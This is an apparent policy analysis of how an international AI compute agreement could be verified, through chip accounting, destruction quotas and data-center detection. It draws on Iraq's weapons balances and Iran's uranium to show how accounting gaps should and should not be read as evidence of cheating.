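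Miotti and Aguirre also propose limits on how fast a cluster can compute. Miotti's limit is 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s at full speed, and Aguirre's is 10^20, or about 100,000. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would reach 10^27 operations in about 290 days, but one at Miotti's would need almost eight years. A hidden cluster of slightly more than 10,000 H100s would therefore violate Miotti's limit long before it completed a forbidden run.

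The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites works in a similar way. A cluster of 16 would need five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single cluster is little threat to the ban. But it could pass 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring should begin, in 18 days. Sixty clusters together could complete a 10^24 run in a month, with hardware that cost about $30 million. A limit near the frontier is practical to verify because breaking it takes thousands of expensive chips, but the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is harder to verify because 80 chips could break it in a year.

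An early attempt to define how large a loss of chips would matter came from research on export controls. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposed an inspection program designed to detect a loss of 10,000 chips, because a leading AI developer then needed thousands or tens of thousands. Its ideal was to keep smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one developer needed.

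Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They deliberately avoid a more precise number because they worry it would suggest that a particular quantity is especially significant. A slightly smaller cluster can do the same work in slightly more time, and slightly less computing produces a slightly weaker model. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is also approximate, but it reflects a physical threshold, since too little plutonium will not explode. A threshold for chips would be a policy choice, though inspectors would still need one to decide how many chips to check.

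A very low threshold would also bring in hardware that no chip register covers. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s. On that basis, about 240 gaming cards could match the 80 H100s that would break a 10^24 limit in a year, although slower connections between the cards would make training less efficient. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that most processors outside data centers are too weak to need monitoring for now, but that as algorithms improve, governments will have to revise which chips count.

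### Small percentages of a large stock

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 1% error in that count would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^27 operations in about five months. Inspectors face the same difficulty at a large plutonium plant, where a measurement error of about 1% is ten times the amount they want to detect.

| Amount that inspectors want to detect | Quantity | Share of the total |
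|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for one bomb, at a plant handling 8 tonnes a year | 8 kg | 0.1% |
| Chips for a 10^27 run in a year | 80,000 | 0.4% of the world stock |
| Chips for a 10^25 run in a year | 800 | 0.004% |
| Chips for a 10^24 run in a year | 80 | 0.0004% |

Under a 10^27 limit, a worldwide chip account could therefore be four times less accurate than the plutonium account would need to be, but under a 10^24 limit it would have to be 250 times more accurate. Accounting for one country's chips is easier because the stock is smaller. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory, and a gap of 80,000 would be more than 4% of that.

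Inspectors can overcome this problem for chips on a register by checking more of them. Suppose the register lists 20 million chips of equal power and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a loss, the confidence level that CNAS used. They would need about 4,600 checks if 10,000 chips were missing, 46,000 if 1,000 were missing, and 570,000 if 80 were missing. CNAS estimated that a check would cost about $200, assuming that owners could mail single chips to an inspection office. Even the largest sample would cost about $114 million, very little compared with the value of the chips.

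The uncertainty is much larger for chips that were never on a register. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^27 operations in 100 days if someone gathered them into one cluster. Smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so the total overstates what any one buyer could do.

### Destroying most of the chips

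Under a simpler kind of agreement, each country would destroy a fixed share of its chips. Inspectors could watch the destruction and would not have to find out what the remaining chips were computing. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about caps on ownership, which inspectors can verify by looking only for undeclared clusters.

However, the agreement would depend heavily on an accurate total, because a country would keep any chips it had hidden. If the hidden chips equal a share m of the declared stock and the country destroys a share c of that stock, the excess is:

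excess over the intended remainder = m ÷ (1 − c)

With m at 5%, the excess grows quickly as the cuts get deeper:

| Share destroyed | Intended remainder | Actual remainder | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 500% |

To keep the excess to 10% of the permitted stockpile after a 90% cut, the other side would have to be sure that no more than 1% of the original stockpile was hidden. After a 99% cut, the limit would be 0.1% of the original.

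The importance of a hidden cluster also depends on how much computing power everyone else keeps. If the rest of the world is lawfully running 20 million H100-equivalents, a secret cluster of 100,000 adds little to a country's relative strength, though it could still complete a prohibited training run. If the rest of the world has cut its stock to 200,000, the same cluster is half as large as all the others combined. But deep cuts would also help inspectors, because an unexplained data center would stand out more among fewer lawful ones.

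Deep cuts would also be expensive, because even old AI chips can do useful civilian work, whereas nuclear warheads beyond those a country needs for deterrence contribute almost nothing to its economy. Governments would therefore have an economic reason to prefer a smaller cut, which would also allow a larger error in the count.

### Whether a 5% error is achievable and small enough

Some supporters of mutual chip destruction think intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5%. They expect governments to start hiding chips in earnest only late in the development of AI, so most earlier purchases should have left ordinary business records. Governments that wanted an agreement could also show each other how many chips they had. These supporters consider a 5% error small enough for a basic agreement.

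Skeptics point to public estimates of Huawei's production in 2025, which range from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000. They doubt that American or Chinese intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Governments negotiating in a hurry would also find it especially hard to resolve disputes over whether to trust each other's production records.

For China's stock, the public evidence favors the skeptics. Five percent of 1.8 million H100-equivalents is 90,000, while ChinaTalk's 90% range for Chinese-made chips alone spans 540,000. Intelligence agencies have informants and intercepted messages that ChinaTalk lacks, but outsiders can't tell how much these narrow the range. The optimists have a better case for American chips. The leading public model of Nvidia's sales estimated computing power only about 7% below the company's own figures, but even a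 good sales estimate doesn't show where the chips are now.

The same percentage error also means different amounts of computing power for the two countries. Seven American companies own about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Five percent of that is 785,000, which is more than two-fifths of the computing power on Chinese territory. China would therefore have reason to insist on a much smaller percentage error for the American stock than the United States would need for China's.

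Whether a 5% tolerance is tight enough depends on the agreement. It would be adequate for a deal to destroy half of all chips, since each side would keep at most about 10% more than intended. Under a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, it would be borderline for China, where 90,000 hidden H100-equivalents would take about 320 days to complete a forbidden run. It would be too loose for the United States, where 785,000 would take 37 days. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it would be far too loose for both countries.

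### Failing chips and improving algorithms

Stolen plutonium remains usable for decades, but hidden chips wear out. CNAS estimated that about 5% of A100s would fail each year in heavy use, but the evidence for this estimate is thin. The manufacturer's specification implies a failure rate below 1%, and CNAS multiplied it by five because older chips in the Titan supercomputer had failed about five times as fast as their specification implied. If 5% is right, 81% of the chips in a hidden cluster would still work after four years. At the 28% yearly rate that CNAS gives for Titan, only 27% would. A secret project could not send broken chips back to the manufacturer, and it would have trouble getting new ones if monitors were tracking production.

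Chips also become outdated. According to IFP (the Institute for Progress), developers have kept using earlier generations to train frontier models for roughly four years. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise gives AI chips a life of only a few years. But a chip becomes outdated because competitors have better ones, so old chips would stay competitive for longer if an agreement slowed the production of new ones. A working H100 will also take as long to complete a 10^24 run in 2030 as it does now, so only physical failure reduces the number of forbidden runs a hidden cluster can perform.

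Better algorithms make each surviving chip more dangerous, and this far outweighs the effect of wear. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a job that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 12 in four years. Losing 5% of a hidden cluster each year would offset an algorithmic improvement of only about 5% a year, and even Titan's failure rate would offset only about 40%.

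Progress at that rate would also make the looser training limits obsolete. After a little over six years, a training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^27 today. The gap that inspectors would need to detect would then have shrunk from 80,000 chips to 80.

Scher and colleagues would enforce the draft treaty's restrictions on research partly through interviews and whistleblower programs, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research. A secret project might not match the threefold rate on its own, because it would have little computing power for experiments, but it could use anything researchers elsewhere published.

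### What is visible from outside

A few kilograms of plutonium can sit unnoticed in a vault, but working chips need power, cooling and network connections. This makes a large hidden cluster much easier to find than the same number of chips in boxes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the outward signs of a cluster become weaker as the site gets smaller. The last column of the table below gives the number of operations each site could perform in a year at 40% of full speed.

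| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 1.3 × 10^24 |

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter container, and one with 10,000 fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

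Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Their main evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. Although the analysis shows that outsiders can find sites of that size, they may also be able to find smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

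Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider this range very uncertain and think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Electricity records might help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a secret project could generate its own power and never appear in a utility's records.

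A site at the 10,000 threshold would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations, but it could perform 10^25 in a month and 10^24 in three days. Satellites are therefore much more useful under a loose limit than under a strict one. Under the strictest limit, the chips in a single container could complete a forbidden run in less than ten months.

Even under a loose limit, somebody could train one model across several small sites. Eight sites with 10,000 chips each could together perform 10^27 operations in a year. MIRI warns that monitoring only large data centers would encourage cheaters to do this. Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that spreading training across sites reduces efficiency only slightly, but this assumption is deliberately pessimistic and isn't evidence that such training works well. If it works badly, 2,000 missing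 chips scattered among 100 owners are much less worrying than 2,000 in one building.

Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more promising than searching for secret data centers, because many small sites might work as one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once monitors could follow every new chip from the factory, inspectors would need to look for hidden sites only at the start of an agreement, because no new chips could reach those sites afterwards.

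## When a gap is read as a secret program

A gap of 80,000 chips would be large enough to matter under a training limit of 10^27 operations, but its size alone would not show that a government was hiding anything. Chips are "unaccounted for" when inspectors cannot match the records to what they have seen. They are "hidden" when somebody has them and is concealing them. To get from a gap to a secret AI program, another government has to believe five things:

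1. The missing chips existed, so the books were right.
2. Inspectors looked everywhere the chips could lawfully have been.
3. The chips still exist and still work.
4. The government under inspection controls them.
5. It is using them, or plans to use them, for something the agreement forbids.

Any of these five claims can be false. The familiar explanations (a double entry, an unvisited warehouse, unrecorded scrapping, smuggling) each contradict one of the first four. The fifth can be false even if a ministry is concealing working chips, because it may be using them only for permitted military work. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true when the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or 33%, so an official could find every step convincing and still be wrong about the conclusion two times out of three.

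### Testing the inference with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a gap that is likelier under cheating than under honesty should raise a rival's suspicion:

P(cheating given a gap) = (c × p) ÷ (c × p + h × (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of cheating before the count, c is the chance that a cheating country shows a gap, and h is the chance that an honest one does.

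Suppose a rival government starts with a 5% suspicion that a country is cheating and thinks a cheating country would show a gap 90% of the time. After a gap appears, the probability of cheating is about 7% if honest countries show such gaps 60% of the time (0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.57)), and about 49% if they show them only 5% of the time (0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.0475)). These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often honest countries would show chip gaps, because no country yet reports its chips to inspectors.

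The count and the prior suspicion are the same in both cases. The only difference is how often an honest government's account would come up short, and smuggling is a major reason why that might happen often. If traders regularly take chips out of Malaysia without telling anyone, Malaysia's account will be short in most years whatever its government does, so a shortage there is weak evidence against the government. A dishonest government could also move 5,000 chips to a secret site and blame smugglers, and inspectors would know of enough real smuggling cases to find the story believable.

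The chance that a cheating country shows a gap may be much lower than 90%. A government that never declared its secret chips has nothing missing from its books, and it may keep unusually careful records to avoid attention. If 40% of cheating countries and 60% of honest ones showed gaps, a gap would *lower* the probability of cheating from 5% to about 3%.

The calculation also has to specify the size of the gap. If honest countries with a million chips were often 500 short but almost never 50,000 short, the larger gap would be far stronger evidence that something unusual had happened.

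### Iraq's balances

In 2002 and 2003, governments read gaps in Iraq's accounts of its chemical and biological weapons as evidence of secret programs. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up those weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq was supposed to declare everything, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was to check the declarations and supervise the destruction. Instead, Iraq held back part of its stock and secretly destroyed large quantities in the summer of 1991.

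Inspectors then spent years trying to reconstruct what had happened. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) contains the resulting material balances. Inspectors accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. They had the supplier's delivery data, including engine serial numbers. When they dug up the remains of 85 missiles that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed, they identified engines from 83.

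The chemical weapons accounts were much worse:

| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Shells filled with mustard gas | 550 lost shortly after the war | Where the shells were |
| R-400 aerial bombs | More than 1,000 secretly destroyed | What had happened to about 500 of them |
| VX, a nerve agent | 3.9 tonnes made, none put into weapons | How much Iraq made in 1990, and whether it filled any warheads |
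| Chemical bombs dropped in the 1980s | About 6,000 more than in an Iraqi document | Which figure was right |

The discrepancy over the bombs came from a document that an inspector found in July 1998 and that Iraqi officials took back. According to the document, Iraq had dropped far fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Any bombs it had not dropped should still have been in stock in 1991, so the lower figure implied a larger remaining stock. The gap of 6,000 bombs was a difference between two records, either of which could have been wrong, and not the result of a failed search for particular bombs.

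Some of Iraq's excuses were poor. Iraq argued that the 550 missing shells no longer mattered because the mustard gas in them would have decayed. Inspectors then recovered a dozen similar shells at a former storage site and found that the gas was still 94 to 97% pure after seven years.

For biological weapons, UNSCOM could not draw up a balance at all, because it had no reliable figure for either production or destruction.

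### When the suspicion was right

Until July 1995, Iraq denied ever having a biological weapons program. UNSCOM had found that Iraq could not account for materials and equipment suitable for such a program, and in April 1995 it reported a high risk that Iraq had bought them to make biological agents. In July, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program. In August, after the defection of Hussein Kamal, the general in charge of weapons production, Iraq admitted that it had also made biological weapons.

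The inference worked here because an honest country could probably have explained the purchases. Hospitals and vaccine plants use the same supplies and keep records of their use. Inspectors also had other evidence of the program by then.

UNSCOM had earlier made the opposite mistake. In its first four years it reported favorably on parts of Iraq's compliance, mostly by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. The documents Iraq handed over after Kamal's defection showed that it had misled the inspectors very substantially, and UNSCOM had to revise those conclusions. Anyone judging Iraq's accounts after 1995 had good reason to start out highly suspicious.

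### Blix's warning

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC, chaired by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) gave the Security Council more exact figures for the bombs. Iraq had declared that it dropped 19,500 bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the document recorded 13,000. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix told the council that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none.

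In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) returned to the 1,000 tonnes. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, but he could not exclude the possibility. By then his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at more than 300 sites. The only banned weapons they had found were a small number of empty chemical munitions.

Blix's organization, UNMOVIC, was less careful about anthrax. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), an UNMOVIC working document dated 6 March, argues that Iraq had made about 7,000 litres more than it declared. Making that much would have taken about 140 kg of yeast extract, and Iraq had said that 167 kg was lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also estimated that Iraq had stored about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from Al Hakam, its main production plant. Iraq said it had destroyed its bulk anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August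 1991. UNMOVIC thought this improbable, since inspectors could have arrived there at any time, and concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that the 10,000 litres "was not destroyed and may still exist".

The last step of the argument fails because, even with evidence that Iraq did not destroy the anthrax at Al Hakam, Iraq could have destroyed it somewhere else.

### How governments used the gap

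By October 2002, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons again and probably had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes. The US president later appointed the WMD Commission to explain why they were wrong, and its *Case Study* traces how they reached these conclusions. Analysts had little direct information, so they started from Iraq's history of using chemical weapons, concealing its programs, and failing to account for stocks it had declared. The commission thought this history made it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had weapons, but it criticized analysts for letting the suspicion turn into a presumption and beginning to demand proof that Iraq did not have them.

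Some analysts also took contradictory evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. This violates Bayes' rule, because if finding weapons at a suspect site would make a stockpile more likely, finding nothing there must make it less likely, even if only slightly. Suppose an analyst in late 2002 was 80% sure that Iraq had a large stockpile and thought that 400 inspections would have an even chance of finding it if it existed. After the inspectors found nothing, the analyst should have been about 67% sure.

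The claim about renewed production depended mainly on satellite pictures of a type of tanker truck that Iraq had once used to move chemical weapons. Analysts believed they were seeing more of these trucks from March 2002, the same month the United States expanded its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites. The commission thinks the apparent increase may have come at least partly from the extra pictures. After the war, analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

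The Bush administration justified the invasion of Iraq by claiming that the country had banned weapons. The accounting gap was only part of that case. It mainly made weak evidence look stronger, including claims invented by an informant code-named Curveball, who supplied nearly all the information about supposed mobile germ-weapon laboratories.

Inspectors were still trying to close some of the gaps when the UN withdrew them on 18 March 2003, the day before the invasion. In the weeks before the war, Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of people who had taken part in the secret destruction of 1991. Blix reasons in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003) that if Iraq still knew who had done the work, it should also have records of how much they destroyed. UNMOVIC asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten agreed to its conditions.

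### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it found no credible sign that production had resumed. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions from before the 1991 war. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, UNSCOM could not account for the 550 mustard shells and some 16,000 unfilled munitions mainly because of Iraq's secret destruction program.

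The investigators found that Iraq had lied about anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex on biological warfare (BW), concludes that Iraq probably made thousands of litres that it never declared. But Iraqi staff had deactivated some of it and dumped it near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces at Radwaniyah, among the barracks of his special guards. They were afraid to tell the regime where they had put it, so they did not tell the UN either. Rod Barton, a microbiologist who took part in the interrogations, dated the dumping to July 1991, according to The Washington Times (2005).

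The gap never closed completely, because the Iraq Survey Group could not prove that Iraq had destroyed all the undeclared anthrax. The group saw only a very small chance that Iraq had kept any. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, the group's leader, told the US Senate he could not definitively answer some questions about retained stocks but judged that there were none. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programs once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran.

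The mistake is easier to see with three possibilities instead of two. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that Iraq had been honest, a 40% chance that it had lied but no longer had the weapons, and a 40% chance that it was still hiding them. Suppose also that the chance of a large gap is 20% in the first case and 90% in each of the others. After seeing the gap, the analyst should put honesty at about 5% and each of the other two at about 47%. The gap is good evidence that Iraq lied, but it doesn't help the analyst tell whether Iraq secretly destroyed the weapons or kept them, because both would produce the same gap.

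A chip account could mislead a rival in the same way. A data center manager who illegally sold 2,000 chips might report them as scrapped and forge the paperwork. Inspectors who found the forgery would know that somebody had lied, but not whether the chips were in a secret government cluster, and the government might not know either.

### Iran's missing and uncounted uranium

In Iran, inspectors connected a discrepancy in the accounts to separate evidence of undeclared work. In 2022 the IAEA found that material at the Isfahan plant, where Iran converts uranium from one chemical form to another, contained less natural uranium than Iran had declared. The material came from experiments in making uranium metal at a Tehran laboratory in the 1990s. The IAEA had already concluded that Iran used undeclared uranium metal in 2003 at Lavisan-Shian, another site in Tehran, and the missing uranium was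 a possible source of that metal.

A shortage in decades-old laboratory material would have been weak evidence by itself, since poor records and losses in waste are common in such experiments. This shortage mattered more because it fitted an activity that inspectors had other reasons to suspect. But the match could not establish that the uranium missing from one site was the uranium Iran had used at the other.

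A much larger problem began in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks started. That is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify the stock since the attacks and had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer rely on its earlier measurements and seals to establish where the material was.

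This uranium was not "material unaccounted for" in the accountant's sense, because there was no count to compare with the 440.9 kg in the books. The lack of a count was to be expected whether the uranium was under rubble, in tunnels or at a site unknown to the inspectors. Iran's refusal of access was more informative, but Iran also had a reason to refuse other than hiding a weapons program. A government whose nuclear sites have just been attacked may fear that telling inspectors where its uranium is will help its enemies attack again.

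Chip inspectors could face the same situation if a war or political crisis interrupted their visits. Every chip in the country would then be uncounted, and a rival could claim that the whole stock was missing.

### What a rival would make of a chip gap

Two officials can look at the same gap in a chip account and reach very different conclusions, because they start with different suspicions. This table uses the same illustrative figures as before, with a 90% chance of a gap under cheating:

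| Suspicion before the count | After a gap, if 60% of honest countries show one | After a gap, if 5% of honest countries show one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 49% |
| 30% | 39% | 89% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |

If gaps are common among honest countries, finding one should barely change the view of either the trusting official or the suspicious one. The suspicious official may still cite the gap as proof of a secret program, although nearly all of that official's 86% confidence predates the count.

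Some Americans would start near the bottom of the table. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing favors arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. They infer this from China's record on trade agreements. That record is relevant to an official's initial suspicion, but an official who has already counted it there should not count it again when a gap appears.

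Smugglers mostly take chips into China, so smuggling is a better explanation for unregistered chips that inspectors find in a Chinese data center than for registered chips missing from one. If Beijing blamed smugglers for a shortage of 20,000 registered chips, inspectors could reasonably doubt it, because chips sell in China for several times the American price and smugglers would have little reason to take them out.

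Secret intelligence could greatly change the estimated probability of cheating. Suppose a gap is 1.5 times as likely under cheating as under honesty, and an intercepted message about a hidden cluster is ten times as likely. If the two are independent, the combination is 15 times as likely under cheating, which raises a 5% probability of cheating to 44%. If the message only repeats a rumor that the gap started, it adds almost nothing. The WMD Commission found that a stream of daily reports on Iraq had given an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Something similar could happen with chips if a gap led agencies to point more satellites at Chinese industrial sites, where they would find more buildings with unexplained cooling equipment.

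Inspectors need such intelligence because governments have satellites, informants and intercepted messages that an international body lacks. Baker notes that the IAEA relies on voluntary tips from national agencies to identify undeclared nuclear sites. In Iraq, one tip led UNMOVIC to documents about uranium enrichment in a private home, while others led to sites where inspectors found nothing banned. But Blix told the Security Council that inspectors could report only evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly. A government with a secret source may therefore be certain of something that the inspectorate cannot confirm, and other countries will have to decide how far to trust that government.

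Domestic politics affects how much doubt a government will accept. Daley describes a dispute over proposals to ban nuclear tests. A country could greatly weaken the signal reaching distant seismometers by setting off an underground explosion in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed, and both had real technical arguments. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every imaginable way of evading it as proof that nobody can verify it. A government that had staked its reputation on the agreement would instead be tempted to explain away signs of a violation, since admitting one would mean admitting that its policy had failed.

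Analysts can also misread evidence without political pressure. They did so on Iraq, and the WMD Commission found no evidence that such pressure had altered their judgments.

### False accusation and excused cheating

A government that has to respond to a gap can make two mistakes. It can accuse an honest country, or it can excuse a cheating one. Suppose inspectors close 1,000 national accounts over many years, 50 of them from countries that are cheating, and treat every gap as proof:

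| Result | Honest countries show gaps 60% of the time | Honest countries show gaps 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating countries accused | 45 | 45 |
| Cheating countries missed | 5 | 5 |
| Honest countries accused | 570 | about 48 |

With a high honest rate, there are more than 12 false accusations for every correct one. Excusing every gap would avoid the false accusations, but the inspectors would miss all 50 cheats.

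Where to draw the line depends on how much each mistake costs. If F is the cost of a false accusation and M is the cost of excusing a cheat, accusing is the better choice when:

probability of cheating > F ÷ (F + M)

If excusing a cheat is nine times as bad as making a false accusation, the threshold for an accusation is a 10% probability of cheating. A gap that raises the probability to 49% is then enough for an accusation, but one that raises it to only 7% is not. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and neither gap is enough.

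The threshold also depends on what the accusing government does next. Asking an honest country for the serial numbers and repair records of its missing chips does little harm, so inspectors should ask even on slight suspicion. Sanctions on an honest country do much more harm, and an attack could be disastrous. The United States and its allies fought a war over weapons Iraq did not have. A false accusation could also destroy an AI agreement, because the accused country would have little reason to keep obeying rules it was being punished for breaking.

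Waiting is also risky. According to Daley, inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model provide information but no warning. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, a year-long dispute would probably end too late, because about 1,000 missing chips could break that limit in a month. A higher limit would give governments more time to find out what had happened.

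### Whether an unexplained gap should count as a violation

Some people would treat any gap a country cannot explain as a violation, without waiting for proof of a secret program. The inspected country has the records, the staff and the sites, so it is best placed to explain the gap. UNSCOM took this view in August 1998, when Iraq demanded that inspectors either show that it still had banned weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information, and shifting the burden of proof to the inspectors would have made serious errors likely.

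Leniency also encourages cheating. If inspectors excused yearly gaps of up to 1% in an account of a million chips, a government could remove 10,000 chips every year. The first year's chips alone could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month. Baker adds that countries are more tempted to cheat under weak verification, partly because each fears that the others will cheat first.

A strict rule could even make gaps more informative. If countries knew they would have to answer for every missing chip, honest ones would keep better records and have fewer gaps. In the earlier example, cutting the rate of gaps among honest countries from 60% to 5% raised the probability that a country with a gap was cheating from 7% to 49%. The rule would have this effect only if honest countries could comply with it.

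The main argument against strictness comes from Iraq's case. By 2003 Iraq may have been unable to prove how much anthrax it had destroyed, even if it had wanted to. Its officials suggested testing the ground where they said they had poured it out, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that this would reveal the quantity. Telling the truth was also dangerous for the scientists who had dumped anthrax near the palace. Harsh penalties could make honesty dangerous for chip owners too. A company that expected to be ruined for losing 500 chips would be tempted to hide the loss by putting replicas in the racks, which would give inspectors a false count.

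Much of the disagreement goes away if governments separate two questions that they treated as one over Iraq. The first is whether a country has met its duty to account for what it had. The country can fairly bear the burden of proof on this question, as UNSCOM insisted, and failing to explain a gap can justify more inspections or continued restrictions. The second is the factual question of whether the missing items exist in a secret program. Demanding that the country disprove this was the error the WMD Commission identified. Blix maintained the distinction even after the war. In UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), he says that unaccounted-for items do not justify the conclusion that they exist, but also that without evidence from Iraq the world could not be confident that its programs had ended.

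A strict duty to account would be fairer for chips than it was for Iraq's anthrax, provided it covered only losses after the register began. An owner who scraps a chip can keep its serial number and have someone witness the destruction. Chips are more like Iraq's missiles. Inspectors with the supplier's records could still identify nearly all of those from wreckage that had been buried for years.

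## Tracking systems and procedures that could close or settle a gap

A country can answer for its missing chips only if somebody recorded where they were before they went missing. Governments and companies could create such records at six points in a chip's life:

| Measure | Term of the chip balance it tightens | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting at the factory | Chips made | Proposed |
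| Registry of serial numbers | Chips imported and exported | Proposed, with partial reporting under US export rules |
| Sealed and filmed storage | Chips counted, for boxed stock | Routine for nuclear material, proposed for chips |
| Location checks | Chips counted, between visits | Running on over 100,000 Nvidia chips, with a US mandate pending |
| Random inspections | Chips counted | Occasional visits by Nvidia and US officials |
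| Certified destruction | Chips scrapped | Proposed |

None of the six directly measures the opening stock. Chips hidden before the system began will stay outside it unless the owner comes forward or an inspector happens to find them.

### Factories and packaging plants

Monitors at a factory would count chips after the final test, when each working chip gets its entry in the register. They would also have to watch the rejects. Suppose a plant tests a million chips in a year and 60% of them work. A manager who reported that only 58% worked could take 20,000 good chips out of the plant as scrap. This would be much harder if monitors counted the rejects and saw the plant crush them.

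A monitor in a chip plant could count every chip correctly and still record the wrong owner if the buyer used a front company. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through such companies.

US rules make chip manufacturers responsible for checking their customers, but no international body counts the chips at the plants. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data center chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

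### A registry of serial numbers

A registry that kept each chip in the sender's account until the receiver confirmed its arrival would help officials notice lost shipments. If a country imports 300,000 chips a year and shipping takes three weeks, about 17,000 are in transit at any time. Officials could pick out the few that left two months ago and ask about them long before the yearly count.

The registry would not reveal an unreported sale if the seller left the old entry in place. It would also miss chips that were never registered, including most of those smuggled before the registry began.

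The November rule creates a small part of such a record. It adds a license requirement for exports to Malaysia and four other countries. Exporters do not need the license if the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption, but they must report the shipment. The Commerce Department will therefore learn where many chips first went, though not necessarily where they are a year later.

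The rule may also push data centers to record how much computing power each customer uses. Its restriction on remote access applies once a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. At 15,840 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s, enough to perform nearly 10^25 operations in a year. An operator can't tell whether it has passed the threshold without these records. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a license.

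### Seals and cameras

With seals, inspectors would not have to retest boxed chips at every visit. Nuclear inspectors often combine a seal with a camera, so that if one fails they can rely on the other instead of measuring everything again. This method would suit stock like Megaspeed's. The company's 50,000 disputed chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, few enough for a team to test a sample and seal the rest.

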